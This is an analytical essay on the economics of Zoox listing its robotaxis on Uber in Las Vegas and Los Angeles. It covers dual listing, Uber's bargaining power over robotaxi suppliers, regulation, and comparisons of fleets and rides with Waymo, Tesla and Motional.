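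A lack of riders was not the reason. Waymo said the companies completed hundreds of thousands of trips in Phoenix. Even 200,000 trips over two and a half years would average about 17 a day for each of 13 vehicles, and the programme probably started with fewer vehicles. The cars were reasonably busy, but Waymo could keep them busy without Uber because it had been selling rides in the city for years and also had delivery and transit work for them.

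The Phoenix arrangement was also a limited form of dual listing. Waymo appeared in both apps, but Uber described the vehicles as dedicated to the programme, which suggests that each car served one app at a time. If Uber had work for only eight of 13 dedicated cars one afternoon, the other five would stand idle even if people were waiting in the Waymo app. If all the cars could take requests from both apps, those five would pick up the waiting Waymo customers.

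Most of the economic benefit of dual listing comes from using the same vehicles for both apps. Neither Zoox nor Uber has announced a separate group of vehicles for Uber in Las Vegas, so Zoox appears to be sharing its vehicles between the two. If Zoox has set vehicles aside for Uber, Phoenix is a much closer precedent and the case for the deal is weaker.

Waymo has not given up on dual listing either. Vimal reports that Waymo plans to begin direct bookings in Austin and Atlanta alongside Uber, much like its arrangement with Lyft in Nashville. This suggests that Waymo did not conclude from Phoenix that using two apps doesn't work. However, it may see dual listing as a way to keep riders while it builds up its own app, and may leave Uber once that app has enough riders.

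Phoenix is good evidence that dual listing may not last. It is poor evidence that dual listing harms the robotaxi company, because Waymo could take its cars off Uber there without leaving the city or losing its direct customers. But in Austin and Atlanta, Waymo must launch a new app first, and if it leaves Uber entirely, it will have to find someone else to look after the cars.

Zoox has far fewer established paying customers to fall back on than Waymo did. Waymo had sold rides in Phoenix for about three years before it appeared on Uber, while Zoox had charged fares in Las Vegas for only 14 weeks. In Los Angeles, where Zoox's paid service and its Uber launch are due in the same year, it may have almost no such customers. Its own app there will be of little use if most people learn to get a Zoox by ordering an UberX.

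Zoox could reduce this risk by opening its own app in Los Angeles several months before joining Uber, as it did in Las Vegas. It would give up some early trips in exchange for customers who know how to book directly.

### Clean cars and the need for riders

Zoox also differs from Waymo in running its own depots. This almost completely answers the complaint about cleaning and lets Zoox leave Uber without hiring a new maintenance team.

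But owning the depots doesn't settle every dispute Waymo had. Uber still decides which customers to match with a Zoox, and the companies haven't said who chooses where an empty vehicle waits between Uber trips. Waymo's complaint also seems to have been about the quality of the work rather than outside help in general, since Insurance Journal reported that Waymo uses other fleet managers in several of its newer cities.

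Zoox can also reply that, as a small entrant, it needs riders more than Waymo, the market leader, does. Waymo can fill cars through its own app because many people already know it, but many visitors to Las Vegas have never heard of Zoox. If Waymo wanted Uber's help to reach riders in Austin, Zoox has more reason to want it.

This is a good reason to list on Uber, but Zoox does not yet urgently need Uber's customers, because it has had a long waiting list and its fleet is still small. As it builds more vehicles, it will need those customers more and will be hurt more if Uber stops sending them. A company with 100 robotaxis could probably fill them again through its own app within weeks. If Zoox builds 2,000 on the expectation that Uber will fill half of them, leaving will be much harder than it was for Waymo in Phoenix, which had to find other uses for only about a dozen cars.

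## Uber's bargaining power over the fleets it lists

Zoox will also find it harder to leave Uber if Uber can easily replace Zoox's robotaxis with another company's. Uber's power over Zoox therefore depends partly on companies outside the deal, especially other robotaxi makers whose cars can fulfill the same ride requests.

### Why replaceable suppliers get worse terms

A booking site can demand a higher commission from a hotel if guests would be just as happy in the hotel next door. Likewise, Uber can demand more from a robotaxi company if riders would be just as happy in another company's car. Suppose again that a trip sells for $15 on Uber and costs $4 to provide (both figures are invented). If Uber keeps 25%, the robotaxi company receives $11.25. If Uber then asked for 35%, the company would receive $9.75.

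If only one company has robotaxis in the city and riders want them, it can refuse to give Uber an extra $1.50 a trip, and Uber must weigh that money against having no robotaxis at all. But if a second company has idle cars nearby, Uber can send the trips there. The first company must then either take a trip for $9.75 or leave its car parked, and taking the trip leaves it $5.75 better off. The second company faces the same choice, so Uber can ask both for more.

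In the short run, a company with idle cars gains from any payment above $4 a trip, so it might accept a commission of up to 73%. Over several years, it must also pay for the vehicles. Fixed costs of $120 a day, spread over 20 trips, bring the total cost to $10 a trip, so the company can't keep replacing its vehicles if the commission stays above 33%. If Uber took much more than that for long, it would eventually run short of robotaxis.

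Uber could also send trips to other fleets without raising its commission, which is probably the more immediate danger for Zoox. The multiyear agreement presumably sets the commission, so Uber may have to wait for renewal to raise it, but neither company has announced a minimum number of trips. If Zoox's vehicles went from eight Uber trips a day to five, Zoox would struggle to tell whether Uber had favoured a cheaper fleet or the other fleet's cars had been closer.

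### Good terms without any customers

A robotaxi company can lose control of its customers to Uber and still be hard to replace. In Austin, every Waymo rider books through Uber, so Uber holds their accounts and can contact them. Yet Uber reportedly complained of "unsustainable financial terms". Its agreement with Waymo kept other robotaxi companies off its app there, so it could not threaten to give Waymo's trips to another fleet. The terms are secret, but the complaint is what one would expect from a platform that controls the customers and has only one robotaxi supplier.

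A Las Vegas tourist who rides in a Zoox once and flies home to a city without Zoox does not become a repeat customer. But Uber still decides whether Zoox gets that one trip, and it can pay Zoox less if another company would accept less.

### More than 30 partners and about 700 vehicles

Singh counts more than 30 autonomous partners for Uber in November 2026, up from more than 20 in March. He says Khosrowshahi wants developers to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, booking, dispatch and payment. If that works, each new partner strengthens Uber's position, whichever company builds the best vehicle.

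Uber has fewer fleets to choose from today than its number of partners suggests, because some partners don't carry passengers. Mathews (2026), in *Uber ups robotaxi bet with steering-wheel free Zoox rides in Las Vegas*, listed Aurora as a partner for future freight services. According to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), Uber has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers to offer their vehicles "in coming years".

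One of those partnerships combines Nuro's driving software with Lucid's cars. AiSeek reported in November that these cars had begun tests without safety operators in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities, after almost a year of trials with them. Employee rides and fleet production are still to come. Uber had expected a public launch in 2026 but now plans it for the first quarter of 2027.

Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, Khosrowshahi said in results quoted by ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Waymo had 300 cars in Austin alone in April. If that fleet has not shrunk, it accounts for over 40% of the 700, so Uber still depends heavily on Waymo despite having many other partners.

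Uber can replace a Zoox only with another vehicle in the same part of the same city, so its bargaining power varies by location. In August, Uber's app offered autonomous vehicles in seven cities, and Khosrowshahi expected as many as 15 by the end of the year.

### Uber's own vehicles and depots

Uber could also reduce its dependence on partners by paying for vehicles itself. *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) quoted Khosrowshahi in August as expecting Uber to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years, roughly eight times what Amazon paid for Zoox. Some of the money will go to infrastructure, and a good part to expanding where the vehicles operate.

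Uber can replace a partner more easily in a city where it already has a depot, because a new company can enter without building its own site to charge and clean robotaxis. Zoox looks after its own vehicles in Las Vegas, so it doesn't need Uber's depots there, but a competitor might.

Uber owning robotaxis would affect Zoox more directly. Suppose one is parked beside an idle Zoox. Uber would spend another $4 to send its own car, or pay Zoox $11.25 to send the Zoox. Using its own car would save Uber $7.25, so Zoox would tend to get the trip only when Uber's cars were busy. Zoox looked for riders on Uber because of the same fixed-cost argument, which here would put Zoox at a disadvantage.

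Uber may not want to invest heavily in its own robotaxis. Its chief financial officer, Krishnamurthy, said in the third-quarter results that the company applied demanding criteria to investments in autonomous driving. Owning vehicles would also make Uber bear the costs of idle time, which its partners now bear.

### One request, two robotaxis

Las Vegas is the first place where Zoox can see how this competition works. On 13 March 2026, two days after the Zoox deal, Uber announced that Motional's cars were taking its passengers there, with a human operator behind the wheel. Motional first served designated places on the Strip, including Resorts World and Encore, and kerbs throughout Downtown and the Town Square shopping district near the airport.

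Since Motional removed its operators on 2 December, a rider who orders an UberX may get either company's driverless car or a human driver at no extra cost. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reported that this was Motional's first commercial driverless service and that it plans to expand to other cities.

Uber has more freedom to choose between the two companies when their robotaxis are less busy. Suppose that on a quiet afternoon Uber gets 40 requests an hour that either company's robotaxis could serve, and it wants to use robotaxis for all of them. If each company has room for 30 trips an hour, Uber could give Zoox anywhere from 10 to 30. At $7.25 a trip, Zoox would gain between $72.50 and $217.50 an hour, depending only on Uber's choice.

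On a Saturday night, each company might have room for only 15 of those 40 trips. Uber could then fill both fleets and still need human drivers, so it couldn't punish Zoox by favouring Motional. But Zoox most wants Uber's riders on the quiet afternoon, when Uber has the most choice about who carries them.

Motional is also in a weaker position than Zoox. TechSpot reports that Motional has no app for riders, who can reach its cars only through Uber. Its chief executive, Laura Major, said the aim was to "make our rides available to people in an ordinary way". If Uber offers poor terms, Motional can't immediately switch its cars to a service of its own.

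A robotaxi company with no other source of riders may accept a commission that Zoox would refuse, and Uber could then offer Zoox the same terms or send it fewer trips. Hyundai, which controls Motional, may also tolerate losses for some time to establish its cars in the market. There is no evidence that Uber has used Motional in this way, and driverless Motional rides have only just begun.

Besides Motional, Uber can use human drivers in place of Zoox. A Zoox can't make most of the trips that human drivers can. They can make any trip a Zoox can, so Uber never needs a Zoox to complete a particular ride. It might still want one because riders like it or because it is more profitable.

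Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said autonomous vehicles had a trajectory towards being "a more profitable business for us than human-driven ride share", according to TechSpot. At the same fare, Uber can earn more from a robotaxi trip if it pays the robotaxi company less than it would pay a driver. It could also earn more by saving on other costs, such as recruiting drivers, or by owning the vehicles, so his remark doesn't show that Uber plans to push down what it pays its partners.

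### Does Zoox's unusual vehicle protect it?

Zoox's best counter to Uber's bargaining power is that a Hyundai can't replace its vehicle. Four people can sit facing one another in a Zoox, and the ride may be part of a night out. This strengthens Zoox's bargaining position with Uber only if riders value the difference and can choose a Zoox or pay more for one.

Many riders probably value Zoox's distinctive vehicle. Zoox charges more in its own app than a standard ride usually costs, which would be difficult if people saw it as just another taxi. But riders can't specifically request a Zoox on Uber, and those who get one pay the UberX fare. If 100 passengers would each pay $5 extra to sit facing their friends, Zoox would receive none of that $500.

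A rider who requests an UberX doesn't know whether a Zoox will come, so Zoox can't charge extra for its vehicle's distinctive features. Some travel sites sell discounted hotel rooms in much the same way, naming the hotel only after the guest has paid. The guest might know only the neighbourhood and the star rating, so a hotel with a famous rooftop pool can't charge extra for the pool on such a site.

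Riders would have more choice if the app let them request only robotaxis or choose the maker. Khosrowshahi has promised an autonomous-only option once robotaxis are more available and reliable, which implies that they are still too scarce to provide a dependable service without human drivers. Uber has not announced an option to choose the maker.

| What the rider orders | What can replace a Zoox | Can the rider pay more for a Zoox? |
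|---|---|---|
| UberX or another standard ride | A Motional or a human-driven car | No |
| An autonomous-only ride | A Motional | Only if she pays more for any robotaxi |
| A ride with a chosen maker | Nothing else on Uber | Yes |

An autonomous-only option would help Zoox and Motional compete with human drivers, but not with each other. Suppose Uber charges $18 for it, $3 more than for an UberX. If both companies have idle cars, Uber can keep most of the extra $3, because either company would take the trip for less. If both are busy, Uber has to offer them more to attract vehicles.

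Letting riders choose the maker would help Zoox much more. Riders could see the vehicle, compare prices and wait longer for a Zoox if they wanted one. Uber has reason to resist this because it would make its suppliers less interchangeable. Uber could also object that, with so few vehicles, a rider who insisted on one maker might wait a long time.

Zoox's vehicle may still give the company a little protection under the present system. If riders decline Motional's cars more often than Zoox's, or use Uber more after a Zoox ride, a Zoox is worth more to Uber. But Uber would have the figures and no reason to show them to Zoox while the two companies were negotiating a commission.

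For now, the vehicle protects Zoox mainly because riders who want it can book it in Zoox's own app, and Uber can't guarantee them a substitute. At a busy hour, Zoox can refuse a poor offer from Uber because it has customers who will pay $19.50, as in the earlier example. On a quiet afternoon, it may have no such customers, and the vehicle's design then gives it much less bargaining power.

### Why Uber needs Zoox

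Uber's investors feared that robotaxi companies would replace it by reaching riders through their own apps. Waymo has increased that risk by planning its own app in Austin and Atlanta. Mathews wrote that Tesla has declined Uber's offer of a partnership.

If the strongest robotaxi companies left Uber, it would have a great deal of power over those that couldn't manage alone, but its riders might have to open another app for the best-known robotaxis. Zoox is valuable to Uber because it chose to list even though it has an app, a vehicle in service and a rich owner, and could have tried to operate without Uber. Uber can point to that choice when it talks to other robotaxi companies or its own shareholders.

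Losing Zoox would also hurt Uber more in Las Vegas than its long list of partners suggests. TechSpot reports that Waymo began charging for rides there in September, a month after Zoox did. Without Zoox, Uber would have only Motional's robotaxis to offer in the city, and it would compete with both Waymo and Zoox, which sell rides through their own apps.

Uber doesn't need the money from robotaxis yet. If all 700 robotaxis it expects by the end of the year made 25 trips a day at $15 each, passengers would spend about $24 million on them in a quarter. That is about 0.04% of Uber's third-quarter gross bookings of $59.8 billion, so losing Zoox would have no visible effect on Uber's accounts.

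Uber needs at least 1,300 more robotaxis to reach 2,000 in 2027. Zoox already has federal permission to deploy up to 2,500 a year, and it would be an important supplier if it could build even a few hundred for Las Vegas and Los Angeles. Zoox should have more influence while Uber is short of robotaxis than later, when several large fleets may be looking for riders in the same city.

Zoox has reason to ask for protection early, such as a minimum number of trips or a named Zoox option. It could also look for a second platform, if its contract allows it. Uber gets better terms when fleets compete for its trips, and Zoox would likewise get better terms if two platforms competed for its vehicles.

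### How investors saw the deal

There is little evidence of how investors reacted to the Zoox deal itself in March. In her report the next day, the journalist Mathews treated it as another example of Uber's strategy to "play the field" instead of getting too close to one provider. She said Zoox had been slower to launch than its competitors but called it "a clear innovator and frontrunner".

Uber's shares rose on 4 November, when it published its third-quarter results and its target for 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026) put them at $71.26 that afternoon. But Uber also reported a 20% rise in gross bookings that day, so the higher share price is almost no evidence about Zoox, whose rides on Uber were still 12 days away.

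Szumski's *Uber Earnings* (2026), a more useful Morningstar investment research note from the same day, left its estimate of Uber's value at $76 a share. Szumski said that uncertainty about how quickly and in what way Uber would deploy autonomous vehicles tempered his optimism about deliveries. He also warned that driver shortages abroad could force Uber to adopt the vehicles faster than it would like, which might make each trip less profitable.

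Szumski prefers partnerships in which Uber doesn't own the vehicles. He wrote that Waymo's habit of entering new US cities alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance vehicles and keep them on its balance sheet. He didn't discuss Zoox, but its arrangement in Las Vegas is close to the kind he favours, since Zoox supplies and maintains the robotaxis.

Listing other companies' robotaxis spares Uber's shareholders the cost of idle cars, but it leaves Uber dependent on companies that can withdraw their cars. If Uber buys its own fleet to avoid this dependence, its shareholders carry more risk and Zoox loses some bargaining power.

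## How far Uber can close the gap with Waymo and Tesla

Technopolis News called the Uber launch a "distribution boost" for Zoox as it tries to catch Waymo and Tesla. More customers help only if Zoox has enough vehicles to carry them. Zoox had 105 robotaxis in July 2026, and Waymo had more than 4,000 by October.

### What the usual measures count

Comparisons of robotaxi companies mostly use five measures, and a company can do well on one while trailing on the others.

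The number of paid rides per week comes closest to measuring sales, but it doesn't account for trip length or the number of passengers. It also excludes free rides, so Zoox's count was zero until 10 August, although it was carrying thousands of people a week.

The number of vehicles in service doesn't show how busy they are. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulator data to show that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides.

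The number of cities open to the public is an imprecise measure. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, a blog post from 1 September, Herger (2026) listed 13 metropolitan areas for Waymo in the text and 14 in a table, and noted that the total was 15 if San José was counted separately. Waymo's service areas also varied in size, from 50 square miles in Dallas to 350 in Phoenix.

A robotaxi service is driverless only if it gives rides without an employee in the car to supervise. But companies tend to publish miles instead of rides, and those miles include driving without passengers. The cars may also get help remotely. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides.

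The last measure, the number of vehicles a company may build, is only a legal limit. Zoox's federal exemption allows it to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis in each 12-month period, but it still has to build them.

### The three companies in late 2026

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides a week | 400,000 paid (February); 357,000 in California alone (September) | About 68,000 (estimate, October) | About 17,000, all free (estimate, March to August) |
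| Vehicles | 4,000 to 4,500 (October) | About 1,000 Cybercabs certified, few in service (September); no total for Model Ys | 105 (July) |
| US cities open to the public | 15 (December) | 8 (December) | 2, one of them paid (November) |
| Miles a week with nobody supervising in the car | 3.9 million (April to June average) | 558,000 (best week, October) | About 95,000 (estimate, March to August) |
| Federal limit on new vehicles | None for cars with standard controls | None for the Model Y; Cybercab under audit | 2,500 in each 12 months |

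The city counts for Waymo and Tesla come from TechSpot's 3 December report. Several other figures are older because the companies publish slowly or not at all. Waymo releases its safety mileage about three months after each quarter ends, and Zoox gave no fleet size when it announced its Los Angeles launch in November.

The Zoox estimates come from two sets of public totals. In March, Reuters reported that Zoox had logged more than 1 million autonomous miles and 300,000 riders. By early August, the totals were more than 3 million miles and nearly 1 million riders. Over those 21 weeks, Zoox averaged about 95,000 miles and 33,000 riders a week, or nearly 17,000 rides a week if people usually travelled in pairs. Zoox has charged fares in Las Vegas since then, so the number of rides may have fallen.

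*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives the mileage figures for Waymo and Tesla. The estimate of Tesla's rides assumes that its cars drive about eight miles per ride, including empty driving, as Waymo's do in California. If Tesla's trips in Texas are longer, Tesla gives fewer rides than the table shows.

On these figures, Waymo drives about seven times as far as Tesla each week, and Tesla about six times as far as Zoox. Zoox is third on every measure of actual service.

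### How many rides Waymo gives now

The 400,000 figure is out of date. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 30 October 2026) traces it to a February announcement, when Waymo served six metropolitan areas. By September, Waymo was giving almost as many rides in California alone.

Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September, and they gave nearly all of its 51,000 daily rides in California, or about 24 rides per car each day. If its whole national fleet of at least 3,800 cars was as busy, Waymo gave roughly 640,000 rides a week across the country.

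The other method estimates national rides from miles driven. In the second quarter, California had about 56% of Waymo's driverless miles and averaged about 324,000 rides a week. If Waymo's cars elsewhere gave as many rides per mile, the national total was about 580,000 a week. Both estimates may be somewhat high because Waymo's newer cities are probably quieter than San Francisco, but about 600,000 is a better figure for late 2026 than 400,000.

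Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is probably too high. Herger assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the regulator's data show about that number for all of California, including Los Angeles, in the second quarter.

Waymo also plans to grow quickly. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) cites press reports that Waymo expects 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and about 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target looks difficult because Waymo would have to nearly double its fleet in ten weeks. Many of the new vehicles come from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, so Waymo faces steep tariffs and a US ban on importing Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software.

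Money is less of an obstacle for Waymo. Its expansion is expensive, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, but Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

### An upper bound for Zoox

A simple calculation shows how many rides Zoox could give if it never ran short of customers. It assumes 25 trips per vehicle a day, which is within the range Khosrowshahi gave investors for robotaxis on Uber and close to Waymo's average in California. The results are illustrative limits, not forecasts.

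| Vehicles | Rides a week at 25 trips a day |
|---|---|
| 105 (Zoox in July 2026) | 18,375 |
| 2,500 (one year's federal limit) | 437,500 |
| 5,000 (two years' federal limit) | 875,000 |
| 20,000 (Waymo's reported target for the end of 2027) | 3,500,000 |

With its July fleet, Zoox could provide about 18,000 rides a week, or 3% of Waymo's estimated 600,000. With 2,500 vehicles, it would slightly exceed the 400,000 weekly paid rides that TTNews reported for Waymo in March, but remain well below the current estimate. Zoox would need about 3,400 vehicles to match that estimate, and more if Waymo keeps growing.

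Uber would add fewer rides than these totals, because Zoox fills some trips through its own app. Suppose the Zoox app brings each vehicle 15 trips a day and Uber adds 10 more. If 50 of the 105 vehicles are in Las Vegas, Uber would add 3,500 rides a week. That would close less than 1% of the gap with Waymo and about 6% of the gap with Tesla.

Even this may be optimistic. Zoox's estimated 17,000 rides a week between March and August were already close to its fleet's limit, which suggests that free rides had left little capacity for Uber's customers. Charging fares has probably freed some capacity, but Zoox can't gain many rides from Uber without more vehicles.

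If Zoox had 2,500 vehicles, all in cities where it used Uber, the same ten extra trips per vehicle per day would add 175,000 rides a week. Uber becomes important to Zoox's competition with Waymo and Tesla only after Zoox has a much larger fleet, which Uber can't supply.

### Vehicles, permits, streets and riders

The number of vehicles Zoox can deploy is the tightest limit today. Zoox opened a factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025 and said it could eventually assemble 10,000 robotaxis a year there. The federal exemption allows it to deploy only a quarter of that number.

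Actual output seems to have been far lower. Zoox's fleet grew from about 50 vehicles in September 2025 to 105 in July 2026, or roughly five a month. At that rate it would take about 40 years to reach 2,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because the demonstration exemption restricted Zoox's fleet during those months, and the company had little reason to build more vehicles while it couldn't charge fares.

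Zoox's production since August is therefore a better test of the factory, but Zoox has not said how many robotaxis it has added. It would have to deploy about 208 a month to use its full federal allowance. Waymo would need to add more than 1,000 a month to reach its 2027 target.

Uber's customers could indirectly help Zoox expand its fleet, because Amazon has more reason to pay for another 500 vehicles if Zoox can show that people will ride in them. But Uber has not announced any investment in Zoox's factory or any order for its vehicles.

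Permits also limit Zoox, and most depend on Zoox's own record. Uber can't get Zoox permission to carry paying passengers in California or widen Zoox's operating authorisation from NHTSA.

Zoox must also do most of the work of extending its service area. It has to map streets, test its software on them and arrange places to stop. Uber could help a little by suggesting new stops.

Uber mainly helps with the last limit, riders, and this help will matter more as Zoox's fleet grows.

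Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have added cars faster than it found passengers. Preparing for new areas and gradually returning to freeways after a pause of more than two months may also have contributed. If fleet growth explains any of the increase, even a well-known company with its own app can struggle to keep a growing fleet busy.

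### Zoox's plans beyond the Uber deal

Zoox is also spreading its small fleet over five cities. TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*, a summary of a Zoox post from 19 November, says Zoox's robotaxis began driving in Austin and Miami earlier in 2026. The other three cities are Las Vegas, San Francisco and Los Angeles. An equal split of 105 vehicles would put 21 in each city.

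Reuters reported in March that Zoox would expand testing to Dallas and Phoenix and open a command hub in Arizona for its fleet. Zoox usually starts testing in a new city with its converted Toyotas, so its robotaxis may not carry the public there soon.

The announced Uber deal leaves out San Francisco, Austin, Miami, Dallas and Phoenix.

Zoox probably can't join Uber in Austin before January 2028, when Waymo's exclusivity there ends. Phoenix looks more promising because Uber is replacing Waymo there with another partner, but neither Uber nor Zoox has said that the new partner will be Zoox.

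Zoox would also arrive late in most of these places. On 1 September Waymo had more than 300 vehicles in Austin, more than 200 in Miami and 100 in Dallas. Tesla offers driverless rides in all three cities. Without Uber, Zoox would have to attract riders who could already choose between two other robotaxi apps.

### Tesla's approach

Tesla sells robotaxi rides through its own app and has declined Uber's offer to partner. It started the service with the Model Y, an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals. TechSpot reported in December that Tesla offered driverless rides in five Texas cities and three in Florida, and that its website listed Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as the next cities.

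In July Tesla began building the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel. Like Zoox, Tesla designs the vehicle, the driving system and the service, but their vehicles suit different trips. A couple fills a Cybercab, while a group of four would need two of them or one Zoox.

Tesla also wants other companies to pay for some of its vehicles. In *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla is asking fleet buyers to purchase Cybercabs and run them for profit. Lambert argues that Tesla would keep the cars if they were as profitable as it suggests.

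That argument is too strong. Hotel chains let others own many of the buildings that carry their names because they can open more hotels that way than with only their own money. Tesla could have the same motive. But Lambert is right that the offer moves risk to the buyers, who would pay for the cars even if too few people wanted rides.

Tesla and Zoox want outside help with different problems. If Tesla's plan works, buyers will pay for more vehicles. Uber brings Zoox more riders but no vehicles, and Zoox needs vehicles more than it needs riders.

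### Why the Zoox ruling may help Tesla

Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption because its vehicle doesn't meet every federal standard. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets all the standards that apply to it. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios) argued that the July ruling on Zoox made Tesla less likely to ask for an exemption.

NHTSA wrote that no federal performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces the human driver. It added that, when deciding on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance".

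Critics of Tesla often object to its camera-only driving system. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that when Tesla certifies its cars, the ruling "removes any question" about how well that system performs. If the standards don't cover driving ability, Tesla can meet them without proving how well its cars drive.

After the ruling, Tesla still has the problem that led Zoox to go to NHTSA. The Cybercab has no permanently attached brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, and some standards still call for such equipment. Tesla appears to be relying at least partly on the argument that those standards don't apply to a car that no human will drive.

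On 3 September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on treating federal safety standards as inapplicable. Tesla began commercial deployment of the Cybercab in Austin the same day, about five weeks after the Zoox exemption.

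Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that existing standards will stay in force while NHTSA revises them, so Tesla can't certify the Cybercab under rules that NHTSA has yet to adopt. The audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules.

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox's approved petition with Tesla's decision to certify its own vehicle. Zoox also tried self-certification but gave it up in 2025, which is a bad precedent for Tesla, though the two companies may have made different technical arguments.

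If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, Tesla can build Cybercabs without the exemption that Zoox spent 11 months obtaining, and without the limits and conditions that come with it. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla may have to change the car, wait for new rules or file its own petition. Tesla's Model Y service could continue either way, because the Model Y has the usual controls.

Zoox would gain some time if Tesla had to wait, but perhaps not much. Tesla would still have the Model Y, and Waymo, the larger competitor, would not be affected.

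### How many Tesla rides are unsupervised?

Tesla's driverless service has grown quickly from a small base. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the service had covered 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July and more than 1 million by 3 September, an average of roughly 110,000 miles a week between those dates. By mid-October, Tesla was reporting 558,000 miles in its best week.

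For much of this period, outsiders couldn't tell how much of Tesla's Austin service was driverless. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. Bonk's caution was reasonable, since Tesla had been running cars both with and without monitors.

Tesla's mileage reports count the miles driven with no monitor aboard, but calculating the share of unsupervised rides also requires knowing how many rides still have a monitor. A fleet could report 438,000 driverless miles in a week whether those were all of its miles or only half.

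That number, from Austin in the week ending 18 October, led Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to say that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Waymo had averaged about 406,000 miles a week in the city, but as Lambert points out, that average covered April to June, so Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with an average from months earlier. Waymo may have been driving much more in Austin by October.

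The Cybercab's status is just as unclear. NHTSA wrote that commercial deployment began in September with a small number of vehicles, but TechSpot reported in December that the car was not yet available to the public. Both could be right if Tesla has restricted rides to selected customers.

Tesla is ahead of Zoox, although it's uncertain what share of Tesla's rides were supervised. Even if Tesla had overstated its driverless miles by half, it would still have driven almost four times as far in its best week as Zoox did in an average week. If Tesla's total has grown by just 10% a week since mid-October, it had roughly doubled by early December.

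### Las Vegas and Los Angeles

| | Las Vegas | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Paid rides since September 2026 | More than 900 vehicles in September 2026 |
| Zoox | Paid rides since August 2026, on Uber since November | Employees, family and friends since November 2026; paid rides and Uber due in 2027 |
| Tesla | On its list of next cities | Not among its driverless cities in December 2026 |

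Zoox's best chance is in Las Vegas, where it has served the public for more than a year. The MGM agreement may also give it better pickup points than its competitors have, although the companies haven't said whether other robotaxis can use them.

Waymo's advantage is that many visitors already know it. A tourist from Phoenix or Los Angeles can use the same Waymo app she uses at home. Uber can offset some of this advantage by matching some of these visitors with a Zoox. Tesla will have a similar advantage with people from Texas and Florida if it opens in the city.

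Zoox could quickly lose its lead if its competitors brought in the large fleets that their Nevada approvals allow. Even 300 Waymo cars would be almost three times Zoox's entire July fleet.

In Los Angeles, Zoox starts much further behind Waymo. Waymo covered more than 120 square miles there in September, and the city was one of five areas where it was adding nearly 250 square miles in total, according to a late October report, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Zoox is starting in Santa Monica with invited riders.

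The timetable for the public may also be slower than it first appeared. TrustList says Zoox will open its Los Angeles waiting list in 2027, followed by an early rider programme, whereas Hall had reported that the list would open before the end of 2026. Zoox's post gave no date for paid rides and didn't mention Uber. The companies can still meet their mid-2027 target, but Zoox has several steps to complete first.

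Uber could be more useful to Zoox in Los Angeles than in Las Vegas, because robotaxis seem harder to keep busy in Los Angeles. Uber estimates that a robotaxi there makes half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco. Applied to Waymo's California total, that implies about 15 trips a day for each Waymo vehicle in Los Angeles, and nearly 100,000 rides a week across its fleet there. If Zoox started with 100 vehicles and kept them equally busy, it would give 10,500 rides a week. With Uber's help it might reach 25 trips per vehicle a day, or 17,500 rides a week, still less than a fifth of Waymo's estimated total in the city.
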